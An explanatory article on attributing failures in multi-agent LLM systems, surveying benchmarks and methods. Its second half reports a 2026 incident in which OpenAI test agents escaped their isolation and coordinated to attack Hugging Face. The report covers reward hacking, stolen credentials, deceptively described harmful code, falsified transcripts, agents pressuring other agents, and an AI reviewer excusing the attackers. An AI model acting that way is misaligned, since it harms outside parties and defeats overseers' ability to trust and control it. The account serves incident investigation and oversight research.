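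In the middle rows, adding inputs to the outputs raises agent accuracy by 3 points and adding metadata raises it by 2, but adding both raises it by 12. This makes sense because the inputs show what an agent knew and the metadata shows what its job was, and an investigator needs both to judge whether it did that job badly. A company that stores the messages but not the version of the system that produced them would lose most of that gain.

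Re-running the system helped less. The tool picked up to three suspect steps, changed the input at each one to steer the agent away from the suspected mistake, and checked the next three steps. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more traces out of 220. Chen and colleagues stopped after three steps because many failures came from the design of the system, so even a good correction might not have saved the task. The replay can therefore show that a change helps within those three steps, but it doesn't test whether the correction would make the task succeed.

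In Magentic-One, early errors remained much harder to find than late ones. The tool identified the right step for only 8% of early errors, compared with 19% of those in the middle and 52% of late ones. A bad plan may do no visible damage until much later. Most of Magentic-One's decisive errors occur early.

The scores also fall when the tool doesn't have the correct answer to the agents' task. Without it, the tool identified the right agent 59% of the time and the right step 26% of the time. Developers running tests usually know the correct answer, but someone investigating a user's complaint may not.

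### A missed check or the first mistake

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues blame the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent is responsible for catching a mistake and doesn't, they blame that agent. In the conference trace, they blame the checker at step 4 rather than the researcher at step 2.

If "inevitable" were taken literally, the blame would fall on an even later step, because language models vary from run to run and the checker might by chance have noticed the old date at step 8. The second rule, about who was responsible for catching the mistake, is what actually determines which step to blame, and applying it requires a clear description of each agent's job. The metadata includes these descriptions, which may be another reason why removing it hurts performance.

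The difference in definitions also makes scores on the two benchmarks harder to compare. Using outputs alone, All-at-Once named the right agent in 51% of the TraceElephant traces and the right step in 16%, which Chen and colleagues consider largely consistent with the results on Who&When. But the answer "researcher, step 2" would be correct under one set of labels and wrong under the other, so similar scores don't mean that the tools are finding the same thing.

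### Following an error through the log

Several methods from 2026 try to reconstruct how an error travelled. One of the most recent, EMFA, comes from Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. It uses a language model for most of the work, in five stages:

1. It finds the step at which the failure becomes visible, usually the final answer.
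2. It turns the log into a graph, with an arrow from each step that produces information to each step that uses it.
3. It follows the arrows back from the failure, then reads the steps it reached in time order and marks where an error enters, spreads, changes or gets corrected. Separately, it looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress.
4. It picks at most two suspects from the graph and two from the loops.
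5. It asks the language model whether repairing each suspect would have prevented the failure, and chooses one.

In the conference trace, the arrows lead back from the answer at step 9 to the calculation at step 8, and from there to the fee at step 2 and the discount at step 6. The discount was right, so the fee is the most likely source of the error. With the graph, the model doesn't have to judge every step separately, but it draws the graph itself and can miss an arrow.

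Wang and colleagues' DCFA has a stricter rule, drawing an arrow between two steps only if one came before the other, the later step wouldn't have happened without the earlier one, and the earlier step was enough to bring about the later one. A language model judges the last two conditions. Applied literally, the third would remove the arrow from the fee to the total, because the total also depended on the discount. But the model only has to judge whether the earlier step could plausibly have led to the later one, so such arrows probably stay in the graph.

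DCFA also covers failures that no single correction would have prevented. For these, the decisive error is the step whose correction would have helped most.

Liao and colleagues compared EMFA with ten other approaches on Who&When. None of the methods had access to the correct answers. ECHO and SDBL use more elaborate prompts, AgenTracer and GraphTracer use models trained for the purpose, and CHIEF and FALAT, like EMFA, use the structure of the trace.

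| Method | Hand-built: agent (%) | Hand-built: step (%) | Automatic: agent (%) | Automatic: step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| All-at-Once | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| Step-by-Step | 34.3 | 6.9 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| Binary Search | 36.2 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 16.6 |
| ECHO | 67.9 | 26.8 | 67.2 | 27.2 |
| SDBL | 68.5 | 27.8 | 63.5 | 39.7 |
| AgenTracer | 63.8 | 20.7 | 63.7 | 37.3 |
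| GraphTracer | 69.7 | 28.0 | 67.4 | 44.4 |
| CHIEF | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| FALAT | 73.0 | 29.1 | 59.7 | 38.0 |
| EMFA | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

The newer methods are clearly better than the original three, but the differences among them are too small to rank them with much confidence. On the hand-built system, EMFA beats CHIEF at finding the step by 3.45 percentage points, or two logs out of 58. The 95% confidence interval for EMFA's score there is about 22% to 46%, which includes the scores of most other recent methods.

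The comparison also mixes new test results with published scores. Where a method's full code wasn't available, Liao and colleagues used its published score if that was higher than their own result. This favors the competing methods, but the methods weren't all tested under the same conditions. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce ECHO, AgenTracer and GraphTracer and couldn't match the published results, so those rows need particular caution.

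EMFA may also be partly fitted to this benchmark. It includes rules for common disputes, such as whether to blame the agent that wrote a plan or the one that carried it out. These rules help most if they match the conventions of the people who labelled the logs. EMFA found the right step in 50% of the automatic logs with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but in only about 40% with three newer models. If EMFA had captured something general about how errors spread, it should do at least as well with a stronger model, though the prompts may have suited the newer models less well.

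DCFA isn't in the table. Wang and colleagues report that its step accuracy is up to 8.27% better than that of earlier methods on the same benchmark, but DCFA is given the correct answer and EMFA is not.

Some scores on other data are much higher. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, trained a graph-based neural network that identified the right agent in 81.0% of test cases and the right step in 63.3%. On the same cases, All-at-Once scored 59.8% and 20.5%, and the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro model scored 54.3% and 32.7%. ASCon's graph connects each step only to the one before and the one after, so the network has to learn from examples which earlier steps matter, whereas EMFA tries to draw connections to those steps.

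These results come from TracerTraj, a dataset with automatic labels. Some of its labelled failures come from faults inserted into runs, which makes it easy to know where the fault is. But an inserted fault may be easier to recognise than one an agent makes on its own, and a model trained on such data can learn what inserted faults look like. The 63.3% is therefore weak evidence of how well ASCon would do on Who&When.

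### Whether there is a single culprit

All these scores are based on one correct answer per failure, but a failure may have more than one. In the conference trace, correcting either of two steps would have made the task succeed, and the definitions differ on which step is to blame.

Expert labels show the same problem. In TraceElephant's first round of labeling, the annotators' agreement on Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. By the usual guideline, anything below about 0.67 is too low even for tentative conclusions. The annotators agreed on every label after discussion, but three other people might have settled on different labels.

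*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the disagreement directly by having three experts judge every step of 289 logs without telling them what a correct run should look like. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed, all three blamed 16.2%, two blamed 27.8% and only one blamed 56.1%. These figures imply that if one expert blamed a step, the chance that a particular other expert also blamed it was about 48%.

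Some of this disagreement reflects different opinions about strategy. One expert may expect agents to search the web before writing code, while another accepts starting with the code. But the experts could blame any number of steps, so a strict expert who marked every small slip would add many steps that nobody else marked. The 56.1% therefore overstates how often experts disagree about the main cause. A better test would also have asked each expert to name the most important step.

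The resulting benchmark, MP-Bench, accepts several answers. It ranks the steps by how many experts blamed them and compares this with a ranking from a language model that has analysed the log three times. The score gives a weight of 1 to the model's first choice, 0.63 to its second and 0.5 to its third, then divides the total by the highest possible total.

Suppose that all three experts blame step 2 of the conference trace, two blame step 4, and one blames step 1 because the planner should have asked for a link. The best possible total is

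1 + 0.67 × 0.63 + 0.33 × 0.5 ≈ 1.59

A model that ranks step 4 first and step 2 second, and leaves out step 1, gets 0.67 + 0.63 = 1.30. Its score is 1.30 ÷ 1.59, or 0.82, even though the experts ranked step 2 first. It would score zero on a benchmark that accepted only step 2 as the answer.

Scored this way, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.58 on logs from the hand-built system, compared with 0.24 for random guessing. On the automatically assembled systems, whose logs average only 8 steps, GPT-5.1 reached 0.81, compared with 0.42 for random guessing. In and colleagues conclude that language models were better at attribution than earlier research suggested, and that the single-answer benchmarks caused the poor results.

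That conclusion goes further than MP-Bench's evidence. MP-Bench changed the scoring and used mostly newer models, and it doesn't report how often those models named the experts' top step. TraceElephant also points to missing information as a different explanation, one that accounts for a good part of the errors even when only one answer is accepted. Still, MP-Bench shows that a strict score counts some reasonable answers as mistakes.

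Three models from different families, each used once, scored better than the best single model used three times. On a score that gives more weight to steps all three experts blamed, the best combinations reached 0.50 on the hand-built system, up from 0.44, and 0.82 on the others, up from 0.79. Different models disagreed with each other more than repeated runs of one model did, so they presumably shared fewer errors.

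### Acting on a diagnosis

Given 100 failed runs with complete traces and known correct answers, the best static tool in Chen and colleagues' tests would identify the right agent in about 66 and the right step in about 30. A developer who changed the system after every diagnosis would therefore address the wrong step about 70 times. Some of those changes might still help, as fixing the checker would in the conference trace, but others would not, just as giving the checker a better calculator would not.

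A tool this inaccurate can still save some time if the developer checks its answers. Judging every step of a log from the hand-built system took In and colleagues' experts about 31 minutes. If checking one suggested step takes 5 minutes and the suggestion is right 30% of the time, the average falls to 5 + 0.7 × 31, or about 27 minutes, and at 50% it would be about 20. This assumes that the developer can recognise a wrong suggestion, which is doubtful when experts disagree so often.

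Zhang and colleagues found that attributing failures to agents is more useful for studying many failures together than for diagnosing one. Suppose the planner causes 50% of failures, the researcher 30% and the checker 20%, and an attribution tool identifies the right agent 66% of the time. If its mistakes are split evenly between the other two agents, it attributes about 42% of failures to the planner, 32% to the researcher and 27% to the checker. This ranks the agents correctly, so the developer would start with the planner.

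But if the tool blames the checker whenever it misattributes another agent's failure, the figures become 36%, 23% and 40%, and the checker looks worst although it causes the fewest failures. Something similar could easily happen in Magentic-One, where the tool misses most early errors and may blame a later agent instead. A developer can test for this bias by labelling a few dozen logs by hand and seeing which agents the tool wrongly blames.

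Aggregate results are also more useful when a system keeps failing in the same way. *EAGER* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) sorted the failures of three systems by type. In RCLAgent, two types accounted for 95% of the failures, so two repairs could help a lot. However, the published percentages are consistent with a sample of only 19 failures, and the other two systems each had three common types.

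Repairs often don't depend on which agent deserves the blame. In the conference example, the developer could tell the researcher to check dates, tell the checker to open every page, or both. Who&When's definition blames the researcher, but changing the checker would probably do more good because it would also catch the researcher's other mistakes.

The choice of definition matters much more if the agents come from different companies. If one company supplied the researcher and another the checker, the researcher would be at fault under Who&When's definition and the checker under TraceElephant's, on the same facts. Even with an agreed definition and a complete trace, the best tool tested on TraceElephant names the wrong agent in about one case in three, so the companies could use its answer to decide where to start looking but shouldn't rely on it to settle which of them pays.

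## Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did: the Hugging Face incident

The attribution methods in the previous section work on a single log in which agents act one at a time. In the summer of 2026, investigators had to reconstruct a week in which about 1,200 agents acted at the same time, and OpenAI had not meant any of them to work together.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and between 11 and 13 July roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle its datasets, and downloaded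 four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its agents on 20 July.

OpenAI then let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI systems could be dangerous, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), amounts to a global-view audit of the agents' messages and traces.

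### Two sets of records

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They interviewed nine of its researchers in some depth and worked mainly from two sets of records.

The first set was a copy of the agents' main message board. It held about 1.2 million entries, but 87% of these were fragments of files that the agents had cut up to send. Reassembled, the entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files. The second set was about 1,300 transcripts, each tracing one agent's run and including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.

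Most transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a little shorter than a word on average). Even if each were only two million tokens long, one person would need about 100 hours to read one and about 65 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. They estimate that this used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits, or roughly $300 per transcript.

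### Putting the events in order

The investigators first used simple text-matching rules to label entries on the board as file fragments, questions, results and so on. The rules labelled 93% of entries, most of them as file fragments. Of the entries not labelled as fragments, fewer than half got any label, although Wijk and colleagues suspect that most of the unlabelled entries were fragments too.

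A second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then sorted messages by project. The messages were terse and full of abbreviations, so the model also received notes on what the agents were doing when they wrote or read them. It still couldn't reliably distinguish attempts to tamper with the agents' own records from attempts to tamper with the scoring, so the investigators merged the two categories.

Next, the investigators had to rebuild the timeline. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for the actions in between. The investigators looked for moments when an agent saw the real time, for example by checking a clock, and estimated the other times from those. If an agent saw 14:00 at entry 100 of its transcript and 14:30 at entry 160, they would place entry 120 at 14:10.

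They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. But known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where times are easy to estimate.

Finally, the investigators matched each message to the agents that wrote and read it, so they could follow instructions from one agent to the next. One agent, PHASEONE[big], sent around 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Many of the agents that received these assignments passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that led back to PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from about 15% to 49%.

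This matching also showed the investigators that "PHASEONE", which appears in many messages, was an agent's name. They had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects until their third visit, when they had a fuller set of transcripts.

### Testing whether the records were complete

On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much these covered, they took a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the sampled messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of those to an agent.

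OpenAI repeated the search more carefully and found six of the 15. It then checked roughly 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for missed matches, OpenAI and the investigators concluded that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the attack. OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it selected every agent whose transcript mentioned the message board.

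The investigators repeated the test with 100 new messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six to an agent in the set, but found no author for the last. They conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. That claim is slightly stronger than a sample of 100 supports, since the 95% confidence interval for 99 out of 100 starts at about 94.6%. They estimate that they could read a little over 90% of the activity, because parts of many transcripts were missing.

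This test is worth copying because it checks one set of records against another. The investigators couldn't have discovered that most of the attack was missing just by reading the first 285 transcripts more closely. But the test can't detect agents that communicated only through other channels. Wijk and colleagues found several such channels and believe they carried a small share of the messages.

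### What one transcript could not show

The agent that started the main message board misunderstood its own role. When other agents began posting, it concluded that many of them had discovered messaging at the same time. The combined records show that they had found its messages and copied the method. An investigator with only the first agent's transcript might have believed its explanation.

Some transcripts would have been even more misleading on their own. One agent agreed to try something that might end its own run, told the others what it was about to do, and never reported back. Its transcript stops soon afterwards, which could look like a crash, but the board shows that another agent had asked it to volunteer and that others were waiting for the result.

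There were many such experiments. PHASEONE[big] assigned some agents to recruit others for tests that could ruin the recruits' own tasks. The recruiters targeted agents that had little computing budget left or seemed likely to fail anyway, and sometimes pressured them by arguing that one agent's loss would help hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues think this let the group achieve things that no single agent could have, although the group never found the general way to cheat that it was looking for.

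The combined records also give a better idea of how readily the agents joined the attack. About 700 of the 1,200 agents (58%) took part, but many of the others were not on the board at the right time. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned Hugging Face.

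Agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely changed what they did. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

The agents' activity fell sharply at about 01:30 on 12 July because a large share of them stopped running, including all 11 that the investigators' AI tools had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why they stopped, but suspect that some outside process shut them down. Hugging Face didn't cut off the agents' access until 13 July, though its own records could give the impression that this was what stopped them.

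### Why the agents attacked

Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents wanted to find out how OpenAI would score the test, rather than to get the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out a general way to produce the correct flag for any task, so they had little need to steal one. But after reading the published paper on ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag and to fail any agent that had cheated. They hoped material on Hugging Face would help them get past this check.

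OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

Many of the agents could not succeed without cheating. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken through the specified flaw. Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had one of these impossible tasks.

To test their explanation, the investigators had AI tools read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason for joining.

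| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two rows do little to distinguish the explanations, because at least 86 agents must have had both reasons. The main reason the tools picked for each agent is more informative. It was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. However, the investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, and an agent might have wanted the earlier attempts for clues about the scoring. The best evidence for the investigators' explanation is that the agents already had a way to produce the flags.

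The best remedy depends on the agents' motive. If they were after answers, OpenAI could protect the answers better. If they were trying to get past a check that didn't exist, removing the impossible tasks and explaining the scoring might have helped more. The agents might still have cheated within hours, but they might have left Hugging Face alone.

### Three accounts of the same week

Hugging Face, OpenAI and the outside investigators each had different records.

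| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Activity on its own systems | Its research systems and agents | Agents' messages and transcripts |
| Period | 9 to 13 July | May to July | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
| Best at showing | What the intruders reached | Earlier warnings and the response | Cooperation and motives |

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the intruders' actions. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), the company found that the intruders had reached five customer datasets, one database and some code repositories, but saw no sign that an unauthorised software change had shipped. It couldn't tell from these records how many agents were behind the actions. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that Hugging Face at first suspected an AI agent acting on its own.

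They were also weak evidence of motive, because an agent looking for answers might download the same dataset as one looking for clues about the scorer. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* described the goal as stealing test solutions, and Dubach notes that a later correction to the public accounts softened the wording about answer keys.

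OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of its models trying to solve the test, which is broadly true but makes the agents sound more honest than they were. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI does list reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the intended task) among the incident's lessons.

OpenAI's report is most useful on the warnings the company missed. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board, but the staff on call said there was no need to stop the run. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, and responders then found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI made some fixes and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible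 for incident response did not realise at the time that the message board existed or how much it mattered. Several teams had each seen part of the problem, but nobody had combined what they knew.

The accounts also differ on how many Hugging Face login credentials an agent found on 10 July. OpenAI counts 14, while Wijk and colleagues count two that worked, so they may be counting different things. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, but OpenAI had reviewed several drafts of theirs and could have explained the difference.

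Agreement between these two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reports would be, because they rely on many of the same records, all supplied by OpenAI, and OpenAI drew on the outside investigation for its own report. Hugging Face's records are more independent. For example, Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruders on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing access at that time.

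### Unreliable records and unreliable readers

Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious cases, and they acknowledge that they might have missed more careful falsification. Their first search for deception had missed even the obvious cases. Outside records are especially valuable because an agent that can alter its own transcript may be unable to alter another company's logs. Matching the 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's records to the transcripts one by one would be a good test of both sources.

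The copy of the message board may also have been altered, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control of the underlying system to edit or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues think significant changes are unlikely, since every deletion attempt they saw had failed and the agents had little reason to try. But they had no transcripts from the last few days before the copy was made.

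The AI tools that read the records caused more trouble. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. Together, the tools produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that was often hard to follow, and the investigators could check only part of it.

The results also depended on how the investigators phrased their searches. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but an earlier search with looser criteria found about 50%. Numbers like these are rough estimates.

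Some of the errors probably favoured the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent-sounding description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another AI tool suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the submission.

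Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The main model, an internal prototype, accounted for about 95%. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice Sol lying in its analysis but aren't confident that they would have. Even an honest Sol might share the attackers' blind spots, because language models often make the same errors. OpenAI could have had another company's model read the transcripts too, preferably one known to make different mistakes from Sol. It might not have wanted to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but it could have run a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

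These problems affect some findings more than others. People can directly inspect the records showing that the message board existed and roughly how many agents were on it. The findings about the agents' motives and how rarely they tried to deceive people depend much more on Sol's judgement. Sol's tendency to excuse the agents seriously weakens the finding that deception was rare.

### Who controlled the investigation

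OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well OpenAI responded, or what the agents did on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI limited the published version to 30 direct quotations, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. OpenAI also removed details about how it trained and used the main model. The investigators state that, apart from the omissions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

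The investigators couldn't run the main model either. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access." This may be a sensible precaution, but it rules out the most useful experiments. For instance, the investigators couldn't give the model the same tasks with a clear explanation of the scoring and see whether it still tried to cheat. They also couldn't look for a decisive error by correcting one step and running the agents again.

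Critics called the team too small and the scope too narrow. They objected that OpenAI had chosen the period, withheld the main model and kept the power to redact, and that the investigators needed OpenAI's goodwill to get access to future incidents. Some argued that the investigators should have refused these terms, while others wanted the law to require companies to accept outside investigations after serious incidents.

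The investigators concede part of this. They write that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. But they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the free credits, and they say that OpenAI's staff were forthcoming and provided more data on request. In a summary published the next day, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the data OpenAI had shared "sets an excellent precedent".

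The critics are right that the investigation's scope was too limited to show the public whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents in June, which may be the most important question about the company's conduct. But if the investigators had refused the terms, the result would probably have been worse, because the main public account of the agents' reasoning would have been OpenAI's own. The investigators also had some leverage. After they wrote in a draft that their transcripts covered only a minority of the attack, OpenAI confirmed the problem and supplied a much fuller set.

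The NTSB had a stronger position in the Tempe case because it could subpoena records and Uber had no power to decide which questions the investigators could answer.

### What METR wants next time

In July, before this investigation began, METR had set out what a proper one would need. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to track incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. In May, it had documented 44 such incidents across several companies. The table compares METR's proposals with what OpenAI allowed.

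| METR's proposal | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | Main model unavailable |
| Read complete transcripts | Most of the activity from one week |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the scope |
| Allow weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests retraining a model without parts of its training data to find which parts caused the behaviour. This could be very expensive for a large model, so it seems better to search the existing training data first. OpenAI says the main model had trained while agents had an unintended message board and internet access. A search could show how often the model had benefited from them, and whether training had rewarded it for doing so.

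In September, Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry. The same month, the news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator might have seen the June alert at the time, instead of arriving more than two weeks after the attack. But such access would help only if the evaluator could choose which records to read and could publish the findings without the company's approval.
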